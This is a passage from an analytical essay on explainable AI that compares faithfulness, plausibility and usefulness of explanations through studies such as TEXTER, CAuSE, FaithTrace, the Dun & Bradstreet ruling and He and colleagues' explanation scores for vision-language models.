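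The distinction matters in practice. A network that relies on open water will probably mislabel a grebe on a beach, and a developer who believes it relies on the eye won't look for that fault. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses a legal requirement for faithfulness. US lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Otherwise, a lender could cite a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic such as race.

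### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness to the model's true reasoning process from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which tends to produce plausible sentences that may not be faithful. The 2016 bird system likewise learned its sentences from human captions. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

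Proponents of this view argue that human approval measures only plausibility. People can't tell by reading a sentence whether it matches a network's computation, and if they understood the network well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. For example, the bird watchers who ranked sentences for Hendricks and colleagues could judge how well each sentence supported the species name, but they would have had no reason to change their rankings if a network that worked differently had produced the same labels.

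Comparing an explanation with one a person wrote has the same weakness. The comparison is especially misleading when the classifier is wrong, because the person will usually describe the evidence it should have used.

An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights never show what the model used.

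### What an investigator needs

A causal account requires access to the system or experiments on it, so an explanation that the system generates for its own output is not enough and must be checked. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same rule to systems that their designers call inherently interpretable.

Shanklin and colleagues describe two common measures based on changing the input. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives its chosen label for input $x$, and let $R$ be the part of the input that the explanation cites. Then

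$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x\text{ without }R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(R\text{ alone})$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the part it cites should lower the probability. Its sufficiency score should be low, because the cited part alone should nearly preserve the probability. In the following invented example, the classifier gives "western grebe" a probability of 0.90 for the complete photograph.

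| Cited feature | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red eye | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Long white neck | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The red eye does better on comprehensiveness, while the neck does better on sufficiency. This could happen if the neck is strong evidence for the network but the rest of the body provides much of the same evidence, so covering the neck makes little difference. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

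Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to an ambiguity in the explanations. "Because it has a red eye" could mean that the output depended on the eye, or that the eye was enough to produce it. They think the purpose of the explanation should guide which claim an investigator tests. Covering part of a photograph also creates an unusual picture, so the probability may fall because of the patch rather than the missing feature.

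Many tools report the results of such investigations as heatmaps, which colour the regions that mattered most. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *TextCAM* that a heatmap may highlight a bird's bill without showing whether its shape, colour or texture mattered. They trained two classifiers with the same underlying network, one to recognise the shape of computer-generated objects and the other to recognise their colour. The two classifiers' heatmaps for a picture of a red ball were almost identical. Their method, TextCAM, works out what each internal channel responds to by comparing the images that activate it most with those that activate it least. It then uses CLIP to choose words for the channels that mattered. It chose the right word from a list of six on all 100 test images for each classifier, naming the object's shape for the shape classifier and its colour for the colour classifier.

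This design tests faithfulness well because Zhao and colleagues knew which property each classifier had to use and didn't need anyone's opinion of the words. But they knew this only because they had built the classifiers and the pictures themselves, and nobody has the same knowledge about a network trained on thousands of bird photographs.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues trained a shape classifier on pictures in which colour usually predicted shape; for example, 90% of cubes were blue. They switched off the 175 of its 2,048 channels that were most useful for recognising colour. Accuracy rose from 75.67% to 84.33% on pictures where colour no longer predicted shape, which suggests that the classifier had been misusing colour. But accuracy also rose from 87.67% to 95.33% on pictures where colour was still a reliable clue. If the classifier had simply relied on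 colour as a shortcut, switching off those channels should have lowered accuracy there. The channels were also chosen using a separate colour classifier, so the result is only indirect evidence for TextCAM's words.

### TEXTER: putting the influential features into words

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduces TEXTER, a system for explaining the decisions of ordinary image classifiers. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, translates a classifier's summary of the whole image into CLIP's format and finds the closest phrases. For one picture that the classifier labelled "cat", it returned "cushions", which reasonably describes part of the picture but is unlikely to be the reason for the label. TEXTER tries to isolate the features that contributed to the label before finding words to describe them.

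It first calculates how much each internal unit contributed, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{contribution of unit }j = z_j\times\text{average of }\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial z_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is the unit's value for this image and $F_c$ is the classifier's score for the predicted class. The computer raises all the units from zero to their actual values in 100 steps, and at each step measures how steeply the score rises with unit $j$. In an invented example, a unit with a value of 2 and an average slope of 0.5 contributes 1 point, while a unit with a value of 10 and a slope of 0 contributes nothing. A high activation alone therefore doesn't show that a unit affected the label. TEXTER keeps the six units with the largest contributions.

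The next step is to create a concept image, a synthetic picture that activates those six units as strongly as possible and so exaggerates the features they respond to. A single unit in a Transformer, a newer type of network, often responds to a mixture of features. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore add a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the same information with many more units, only a few of which are active at once.

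Finally, TEXTER translates the classifier's summary of the concept image into CLIP's format and selects the best-matching phrases from a list of 130. A language model writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. For the cat, TEXTER selected "whisker spots". The candidates are a mixture of definitions and descriptions, and the classifier's features determine which are selected. If the classifier relied on something not on the list, such as a photographer's watermark, TEXTER could not report it.

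Yamauchi and colleagues tested whether the concept images preserved what mattered by running them through the original classifiers. With the autoencoder, ResNet-50 gave 83% of 1,000 concept images the same label as the original photograph. For ViT, a Transformer, the figure rose from 11% without the autoencoder to 99% with it, but for DINO ResNet-50 it fell from 79% to 48%. That drop is too large to support the paper's description of the decreases as small. A matching label shows only that the selected features can produce the label, since the classifier may have relied partly on other features when it labeled the original photograph.

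They next used CLIP to measure how closely the phrases matched an image. With ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.2376 and Text-To-Concept 0.2309 against TEXTER's concept images. Against the original photographs, Text-To-Concept scored 0.3174 and TEXTER 0.3108. Each method scored higher on the kind of image it was designed to match, so these scores are weak evidence of what caused the labels. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures don't directly test causal faithfulness.

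A better test used another network to find the region that each phrase described. The researchers gradually deleted that region and recorded the classifier's score for the class, so a lower average score means that the region mattered more. With ResNet-50, the average score was 0.280 for TEXTER, 0.308 for Text-To-Concept and 0.300 for phrases drawn at random from the list. TEXTER did best on all five networks, though the test used only 100 photographs. The test also cannot distinguish phrases such as "cat body" and "striped pattern", because it deletes much the same pixels for both.

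The same team later found more serious problems. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, test a phrase without deleting any pixels. They find the direction $\hat v_t$ in which the classifier's summary $z$ would have to move to match phrase $t$ more closely. They then calculate how fast the score $g_c$ for the predicted class changes in that direction:

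$$\text{influence of }t=\nabla_z g_c(z)\cdot\hat v_t$$

A negative result means that a small move towards the phrase would lower the score. This was true of TEXTER's first-choice phrase for 25.4% of images with ResNet-50 and 62.5% with a Transformer called DINO ViT-S/8. The new method, FaithTrace, reduced these rates to 3.6% and 4.2%. FaithTrace selects the phrases with the highest influence, so its low rates are unsurprising, but TEXTER's rates are a reason for caution.

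A positive influence also doesn't prove that a feature helped produce the actual score. It shows only that the score for "western grebe" would rise if the classifier's summary moved closer to "red eye", which could be true even if the eye is hidden in the photograph.

### CAuSE: writing from the classifier's hidden state

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explains classifiers that take an image and a text together, such as one that answers a question about a picture by choosing from a fixed list. The first part of such a classifier turns the input into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the second part turns the hidden state into a label.

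CAuSE converts the hidden state into a form that GPT-2, a small early language model, can accept as its first word. GPT-2 then writes the explanation. During training, a further network turns GPT-2's numerical outputs back into a list as long as the hidden state, and a copy of the classifier's second part predicts a label from this list. The original classifier does not change. Training minimises the sum of four quantities:

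$$L_{\phi}+L_{TS}+L_{IIT}+R_{\text{match}}$$

$L_{\phi}$ is lower when GPT-2 gives a higher probability to each word of the example explanations, most of which people wrote. $L_{TS}$ measures how far the copy's label probabilities are from the original's, and $R_{\text{match}}$ measures how far apart their weights are.

The remaining term, $L_{IIT}$, is based on an experiment on the internal values called an interchange intervention. The computer runs one input through the classifier and records the values of a random fifth of the units in its second part. It then runs a second input with those units fixed at the recorded values. It does the same in the copy, and $L_{IIT}$ measures the difference between the classifier's output and the copy's. The term is meant to stop the copy from giving the right labels through a different computation. For example, on a set of photographs in which every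 grebe is on a lake, a network that detects red eyes and one that detects water could produce identical labels.

A captioning system describes the picture without regard to a classifier's decision, whereas CAuSE starts from numbers that the classifier computed while reaching its decision. However, the 2016 bird generator also received the classifier's internal summary of the image, and its sentences still weren't faithful, so any improvement in faithfulness must come from CAuSE's extra training.

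During this training, the copy receives the scores that GPT-2 gives to every word in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence, rather than the words that a user reads. The proof that CAuSE mirrors the classifier depends on recovering the original hidden state from these scores. Small differences between scores could contain the necessary information even if the sentence gives an unrelated reason. This leakage problem also occurs in concept bottleneck models.

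The main tests have a similar gap, because they compare labels rather than reasons. One measures how often the explainer gives the same label as the classifier. In another, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues alter the hidden state until the classifier's label changes, then record whether the explainer's label changes to match. Their combined score reflects both the rate of usable outputs and the agreement among those outputs. CAuSE had the best combined score in 10 of 12 comparisons with simpler versions of itself.

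On a set of offensive and harmless memes, with a classifier called CLIP+MFB, this result is less impressive because CAuSE improved only by naming a label more often. It gave a usable label 50.1% of the time, compared with 10.2% for a version trained only on the example explanations, and this raised the combined score from 18.2 to 52.7. The agreement score for the usable outputs fell from 83.0 to 55.4.

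In one example, a classifier answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?", and CAuSE produced "yes because it is black and white". The simpler version produced "the answer is in the sky above the clouds". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues count the first as faithful because it repeats the classifier's answer, and suggest that it may reveal a superficial shortcut. If so, it would be a valuable explanation. But any sentence that began with "yes" would pass the same test, whatever reason it gave. Running the classifier on a colour photograph of the same scene would test the explanation more directly.

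Another test does examine the classifier's reasons. A tool called LIME estimated which words and image regions had most influenced the classifier, and a large vision-language model ranked three explanations by how well they reflected those estimates. CAuSE scored highest on all three datasets, with 1.01 to 1.15 points, where 1 would be an equal share. The lead is modest, and its reliability depends on both LIME and the judging model.

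*WeNLEX* (2026) describes a related system for chest X-rays. It generates images from an explanation and requires the classifier to respond to them much as it did to the original X-ray. The target is the classifier's own prediction, even when a human annotator disagreed with it. This follows Jacovi and Goldberg's advice about wrong answers. However, text can be sufficient to reproduce a decision without stating what caused it.

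### Faithful reports that do not help

Hendricks and colleagues chose not to produce explanations like "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". Such an explanation could be faithful and still be useless to a birdwatcher, and even an engineer would need to know what filter 2 responds to.

A report in plain words can be faithful and still leave the choice of label unexplained. In an invented example, a classifier starts with 1 point each for "western grebe" and "Laysan albatross". The white neck adds 2 points to both, and the red eye adds 3 to the grebe alone, so the grebe wins by 6 to 3. The neck contributed to the grebe's score, but without it the grebe would still have won by 3 points. Without the eye, the two would have tied. Part of the FaithTrace evaluation addresses this by measuring the predicted class's lead over its strongest rival, so a contrastive question,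 such as why the classifier chose the grebe over the albatross, can have a faithful answer.

Sometimes the feature that decided the label is poor evidence for the species. Yamauchi and colleagues show a photograph of a jay that a classifier labelled "little blue heron", and FaithTrace's explanation was "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. If the background did cause the error, a developer needs to know that, even though it would not count as a reason in a field guide. Moving the jay to another background would be a more direct test of the cause than the influence score.

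Yamauchi and colleagues are less convincing about a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch. They criticise the earlier methods for phrases such as "birdseed", partly because these apply to many birds, and prefer FaithTrace's "orange mottled plumage". But a network can respond to birdseed even though birdseed is a bad way to identify a brambling, so a phrase's distinctiveness is evidence of class relevance but not of faithfulness.

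Defenders of the view have a strong reply, which is to concede that faithfulness isn't sufficient for a good explanation but maintain that it is necessary. They can then reject "filter 2 has a high activation" because nobody understands it, and "white neck" because it doesn't answer the question, and still reject an explanation that cites a red eye the network ignored.

It also raises the question of how faithful an explanation has to be. Replacing thousands of numbers with "wetland habitat" makes the report readable but loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfectly faithful explanations will probably never exist, because every explanation approximates the process it describes. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input, but leave the method to other researchers.

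### A simplified model is not an explanation of one decision

LIME, the tool behind the last CAuSE test, builds a simple model that imitates the classifier for inputs similar to the one in question. It switches features on and off, records the outputs, and gives each feature a weight. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues that most research on explainable AI produces simplified models like this and wrongly presents them as explanations.

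"Explaining Explanations in AI" compares simplified models of a classifier to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows a simplified model's limits can use it as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, by asking what the output would be if the input were different. Someone who doesn't know the limits may take it for a description of the whole system. An explanation of one decision is narrower, because it selects the few causes that answer a particular person's question about that decision.

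The simplification can be wrong even for a single input. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt Miller's insect example. Someone who thinks an insect is a bee will probably not change their mind if it has three wings instead of four, since it may have lost one, but may decide it is a fly if it has two. No fixed weight for each wing can represent this. For images, the result also depends on what replaces a hidden region. A grey replacement will make grey parts of the picture seem not to matter, while a blurred copy, which keeps the colours, will make the classifier seem to use only fine texture.

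Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest giving people an alternative input that would have led to a different output. One method searches for an altered input $c$ by solving

$$\arg\min_{c}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(c)-T)^2+d(c,x)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $f(c)$ is the classifier's output for the altered one, $T$ is the output wanted, and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. The weight $\lambda$ forces $f(c)$ towards $T$, and the second term keeps the change small. Because the search uses the classifier itself, the answer is not an approximation.

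Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that the answer may still be irrelevant to the person who asked. They also note that the method resembles work on adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to make a classifier fail. The nearest picture that the classifier labels "Laysan albatross" might differ from the grebe photograph only in scattered pixels that no birdwatcher would notice.

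## The view that an explanation is good if it serves the person who gets it

A photograph with only scattered pixels changed may correctly show what would have changed a classifier's output but teach a birdwatcher nothing. On the pragmatic view, it is therefore a bad explanation for the birdwatcher, though it may be a good one for an engineer looking for weaknesses in the network. Páez (2019) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations are meant to make a model or a decision understandable to the people it concerns. Researchers therefore need to establish what counts as understanding for those people before they can say what an explanation should contain.

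### Understanding without a complete explanation

Hempel required every statement in an explanation to be true. Páez thinks that explanations of neural networks cannot meet this condition, because an output depends on millions of interacting values and nobody can trace it to particular causes inside the network. He would relax the condition and aim for understanding, which people often gain from things that are not strictly true. For example, a subway map gets the distances between stations wrong, and this makes the subway system easier to understand.

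Páez probably overstates the difficulty. A developer can inspect every value in a network, and can show that the bird's eye affected the output by covering it in the photograph, without tracing the whole calculation. The statement "Without the red eye, the label would have changed" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything that happened in the network.

Páez wants a simplified model of a classifier to match the original closely, to come with clear information about its limits, and to be comprehensible to its intended users. A subway map, for comparison, may distort distances but must show the right stations and connections. Páez rejects van Fraassen's account of explanation because he thinks it lacks objectivity. He also disagrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues, who saw the resemblance between simplified models and scientific models as a reason for researchers to look for other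 kinds of explanation. Páez considers the resemblance an advantage because scientific models are a proven way to understand something too complex to describe in full.

For Páez, a person who understands something can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth knows why it is warming, but may have no idea what would happen to temperatures after a huge volcanic eruption. A user who reads that a classifier gave a bird its label "because it has a red eye" can repeat the reason, but may not be able to say what the classifier would do with a horned grebe, which also has red eyes.

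For this reason, Páez is wary of methods that only show which inputs go with which outputs. He thinks users who change an input and watch the result can form only weak generalisations, and that they need some grasp of how the model works to really understand a decision. He also warns that developers are more likely to oversimplify such explanations to suit what users prefer and expect.

### What different people need

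A layperson who wants to check the label "western grebe" has the photograph, little knowledge of birds and perhaps a few seconds. The most useful sentence names a feature that the person can find in the picture and the likely alternative that this feature rules out. Time matters, but Páez notes that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with a real experiment on how long people take to understand them.

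Experts in different fields need different explanations. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, distinguish explanations for lay people, which researchers assess by how comprehensible, persuasive and useful they are, from explanations for technical staff, which have to be accurate, complete and helpful in finding faults. An engineer needs to know that the network responds to open water. An ornithologist may have no use for the network's weights, but will want to know whether the system considered Clark's grebe. Páez makes a similar point about doctors and parole officers, whom nobody expects to become computer scientists. In science, a novice can eventually master the best explanation available, but most users of a classifier never will, so their explanations have to fit what they already know.

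A learner wants to identify the next bird without the system. If the photograph included a signboard reading "western grebe", pointing to it would help someone check the label but would teach the learner nothing about grebes. A definition is more useful to a learner than to the other users, especially with examples. Páez compares this with a logic textbook, where a student first understands the rules through particular examples and later can apply them to new cases. He also describes a 1999 method that shows the training cases a model treats as most similar to the new one. Its designers intended it for doctors because doctors often refer to earlier cases. For birds, the equivalent would be a row of labelled photographs. A researcher would have to test the learner later on new birds, with the system switched off, to find out whether any of this worked.

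A person affected by a decision has more at stake than whether the label is correct. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of an invented bank that scores loan applications. A developer might want to know that two recent defaults added 0.80 to the score for refusal and a poor credit history added 0.60. The applicant would find it more useful to know that another 100 euros of monthly income would be enough to get the loan. The applicant may also ask why the bank set the income threshold where it did, which neither explanation covers.

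### Reasons that could make a decision acceptable

Tajouri and colleagues call an answer to this last question a justification. In their terms, an explanation describes how a decision was actually made, while a justification gives reasons that the affected person could find reasonable, even if they don't like the outcome. For the loan, "your income is below the threshold" is an explanation. A justification would add that the threshold protects applicants from debts they can't repay, and that the bank set it using statistical models and regulatory guidelines.

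Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, define justifications as descriptions of the norms and values that guide a system's use. For example, a lender chooses its threshold, so an applicant can ask the lender to defend that choice. This sense of "justification" differs from evidence in the input that supports a label, such as a western grebe's red eye, which is evidence regardless of anyone's policy. Kolářová and Schmude also explicitly distinguish justifications from generated sentences that rationalise a single output, and cite Biran and McKeown's work as an example of the latter. They accept that descriptive explanations may suit areas with an objective right answer, such as medical imaging. Naming birds is such an area, so a normative justification would add little there.

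Tajouri and colleagues apply the distinction to Parcoursup, the platform French school-leavers use to apply to university. It uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a standard method for matching two groups according to their preferences. The education ministry defends the platform as technically better than its predecessor and as lawful. Rejected applicants mostly don't dispute either claim. They believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and many want to put their case to a person. Heads of courses can receive 500 to 1,000 requests for reasons in a short period, so they usually send standard replies. Explaining the algorithm correctly does not address the applicants' complaint, and citing the law appeals to a different norm from the one they care about.

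The case shows that a true explanation can leave its recipient dissatisfied. It is weaker evidence that better justifications would help, because Tajouri and colleagues interpret published accounts of the admissions system and did not test different replies on applicants. Kolářová and Schmude also present an argument rather than an experiment. They cite a 2019 project in which people affected by a food donation system helped choose its priorities, such as travel time and recipients' income. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere. But helping to set priorities is different from reading a defence of priorities that someone else set.

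Kolářová and Schmude propose that justifications include opposing views and invite challenge. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One of their sample texts gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm a jobseeker. The text is meant to help jobseekers decide whether to contest a rating, so it would serve some of them badly if it left every reader content.

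### The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling

European law gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union of 27 February 2025, sets out what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

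The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm could not meet this obligation by sending her a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that the right exists so that people can express a view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

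*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The word "could" leaves room for other forms of explanation. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the application if their income had been 200 euros higher. Páez would call this a counterfactual, not an answer to "why P rather than Q?", because it describes a hypothetical case instead of a fact about the actual one. It tells the applicant what to change but doesn't explain why income has that effect.

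The ruling supports part of the pragmatic view, since even a complete and accurate formula isn't enough if the recipient can't understand it. But the words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, and the case shows why. According to the Austrian court that referred it, the information CK received, including her score, indicated very good credit, although the system had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

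An explanation that is easy to understand may be hard to check. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the firm told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly addressed this problem by requiring a firm that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judgment concerns automated decisions about people, so it does not give anyone a right to an explanation of a bird label. It also does not require the normative reasons that Kolářová and Schmude want.

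### An early experiment with share prices

If explanations should serve people, researchers can test whether people do better with them. Biran and McKeown ran an early test in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*. Their classifier used 23 financial measures to predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall over the next ten business days. It was right 58.5% of the time on the day after its training period. They took its predictions from 7 July 2016 for 487 large American companies and removed the companies' names.

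Thirty-three online workers with no special knowledge of finance or machine learning answered 1,948 questions about whether to buy or avoid a share. They saw the prediction alone or with a chart of the main features' effects, a written justification, or both. The two workers who made the most virtual money received large bonuses.

| | Prediction only | With chart | With text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
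| Correct choices | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.1% | 32.17% |
| Purchased shares that rose | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
| Rising shares that workers bought | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Average return | 1.71% | 2.1% | 2.79% | 2.42% |
| Said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Any justification improved the workers' choices, and the combination of text and chart did better than the chart alone. But choosing at random between "buy" and "avoid" would have been right half the time, so all four groups did badly. The first three rows make it possible to work out why. If $r$ is the share of prices that rose, $P$ the share of purchases that rose and $R$ the share of rising prices that workers bought, then

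$$\text{correct choices}=1-r\left(1-2R+\frac{R}{P}\right)$$

Each column gives an $r$ of about 0.79, so someone who bought every share would have been right about 79% of the time. Workers bought only about 22% of the shares when they saw the prediction alone, and about 31% when they saw the text and chart. The justifications made them less cautious in a rising market and somewhat better at choosing shares. But even with both text and chart, only 68% of the shares they bought rose, compared with about 79% of all shares.

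The paper also reports that workers agreed with the classifier 81% to 85% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The classifier predicted a rise in about half the cases, so workers who bought 22% of the shares could have agreed with it at most about 72% of the time. Workers' satisfaction rose steadily, even though they would have done better to ignore everything they were shown. The experiment is a useful model for later studies, but Biran and McKeown's numbers are weak evidence that a justification leads to good decisions.

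### Two scores for an explanation

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder situation, in which the person cannot see the picture, such as when a blind person asks a vision-language model about a photograph they took. In the paper's main example, someone asks what time of day a photograph shows. The model answers "noon" and explains that there is a clock on the building and that the shadows suggest the sun is at its highest point. The right answer is "afternoon", but the explanation sounds reasonable to anyone who can't see the clock.

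They propose two scores that a computer can calculate for an explanation. Visual fidelity measures how much of the explanation is true of the image. A language model turns the visual details in the explanation into $K$ yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and a vision-language model, called the verifier, answers them by examining the image. The score is the proportion of "yes" answers:

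$$S_{VF}=\frac{\text{number of questions answered "yes"}}{K}$$

The "noon" explanation scored 0.50 for image relevance. This score does not measure faithfulness to the model's reasoning, although He and colleagues use the word "faithful" in describing it.

Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the others. The program first hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, leaving a text $P$. It turns each possible answer into a sentence $h_j$, such as "The photo was taken in the afternoon", with $h_0$ for the answer the model chose. Another model then estimates the probability that $P$ implies each sentence:

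$$S_{C}=\frac{\Pr(P\text{ implies }h_0)}{\sum_j \Pr(P\text{ implies }h_j)}$$

For the photograph, the probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, while dawn added almost nothing. The score was therefore 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. The explanation mentions a clock and some shadows but not the time on the clock, so it fits "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon".

Contrastiveness is a form of class relevance limited to a list of alternatives. Like the reward in the 2016 bird system, it does not depend on the image, so false details can raise it. He and colleagues therefore also multiply it by visual fidelity, the share of an explanation's claims that are true of the image, so that an explanation needs both to score well. If an explanation of the grebe label makes four claims about the picture, three of them true, and has a contrastiveness of 0.80, the product is 0.75 × 0.80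 = 0.60. A caption that mentions only the white neck might have a visual fidelity of 1 but a contrastiveness of 0.46, because the neck fits an albatross equally well, and its product would be 0.46.

To test whether the scores reveal mistakes, He and colleagues took 500 questions from each of three collections. A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, and MMMU-Pro has questions from many academic subjects. Three models answered the questions and explained their answers. The table gives the average score for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, so a higher number means the score separates the two better.

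| Score | A-OKVQA | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the chosen answer only | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| Visual fidelity | 0.115 | 0.102 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| Contrastiveness | 0.258 | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
| Product of the two | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.161 |

The first row uses an older measure of how strongly an explanation implies the chosen answer, without considering the other answers. On A-OKVQA, comparing the chosen answer with the alternatives raised the difference from 0.150 to 0.258, which supports the contrastive view. For another older measure, a model's estimate of whether the explanation agrees with common sense, the difference averaged only 0.011, so explanations of wrong answers seemed almost as sensible as explanations of right ones.

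A model's own confidence can also reveal mistakes. On A-OKVQA, where LLaVA-v1.5-7B was the weakest of the three models, the probability it gave its answer separated right answers from wrong ones by 0.252, compared with 0.320 for the product. But the probability was much closer to the actual rate of correct answers, with an average error of 0.046 against 0.164 for the product. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, the product did better on both measures, with a separation of 0.090 against 0.055 and an average error of 0.144 against 0.356.

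On VizWiz, contrastiveness did not separate right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the product was on average 0.082 higher for answers marked wrong. He and colleagues mainly blame the marking. GPT-4o's answer "downtown Toronto" for one photograph was marked wrong because it was not among the accepted answers, which included "tall buildings" and "skyscrapers". An annotator checked 20 GPT-4o answers that had high visual fidelity but were marked wrong, and judged 12 valid. But in the same check for LLaVA, whose contrastiveness difference on VizWiz was also small, at 0.041, only 3 of 20 answers were judged valid.

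The choice of alternatives is probably part of the reason, since it affects how meaningful a contrastiveness score is. VizWiz questions have no answer options, so a language model had to invent three wrong answers for each. When He and colleagues replaced the original alternatives in A-OKVQA with invented ones, the contrastiveness difference fell by about half for every model, for example from 0.248 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. The invented alternatives were often very close to the right answer, such as "buttercream" when the answer was "frosting".

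### Whether the scores help people

He and colleagues then tested the scores on people. Each participant read ten questions with a model's answers and explanations, without seeing the images, and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or "unsure". Each condition had 30 participants, who made 300 judgments about 100 questions. Participants did not know that LLaVA had answered half of the questions wrongly. They gained ten cents for each right judgment and lost ten for each wrong one. All were native English speakers in the United States with university degrees, and the researchers did not specifically recruit blind people. The results for A-OKVQA were as follows, with "unsure" responses left out of the accuracy column.

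| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers believed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The product raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4. The random score contained no information, yet it reduced belief in wrong answers by 10 points. Seeing a number, often a low one, apparently made people more suspicious in general, and they also rejected more right answers. The product reduced both kinds of error, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence that it helped than the fall in false belief. Even with the product, people believed almost half of the wrong answers.

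The explanations were the same in every condition, so the study shows that people benefit from a warning about a poor explanation, not that they benefit from a more contrastive one. The name of the score made little difference. Accuracy was 70.2% when the screen described the product as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct, 67.5% when it described the same number as visual fidelity, and 68.5% when it described it as contrastiveness. Participants seem to have treated the score as a general signal of reliability.

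People were sometimes more accurate with a written list than with a numerical score. When they saw which details the verifier had and had not confirmed, their accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% when they saw the visual fidelity score. On VizWiz, where He and colleagues tested only visual fidelity with people, accuracy was 59.4% with the explanation alone, 64.7% with the score and 69.1% with the list. But on A-OKVQA, a list of other answers that the explanation also supported did no better than the contrastiveness score, at 61.3% against 64.1%. Perhaps people who can't see the picture find it easier to use a specific false detail than a reminder that other answers are possible.

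In a second study, participants judged each answer before reading the explanation, after reading it, and again after seeing a score or a list, which separates the effect of the explanation from that of the score or list. Averaged over the seven groups that worked on A-OKVQA, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24% after people read the explanation. Accuracy among those who gave a verdict hardly changed, from about 59% to 60%. The explanations made people more willing to give a verdict but not noticeably more accurate. The rewards may have exaggerated the change, since only the third judgment counted towards a bonus. After the score or list, 7% were unsure and accuracy was about 63%.

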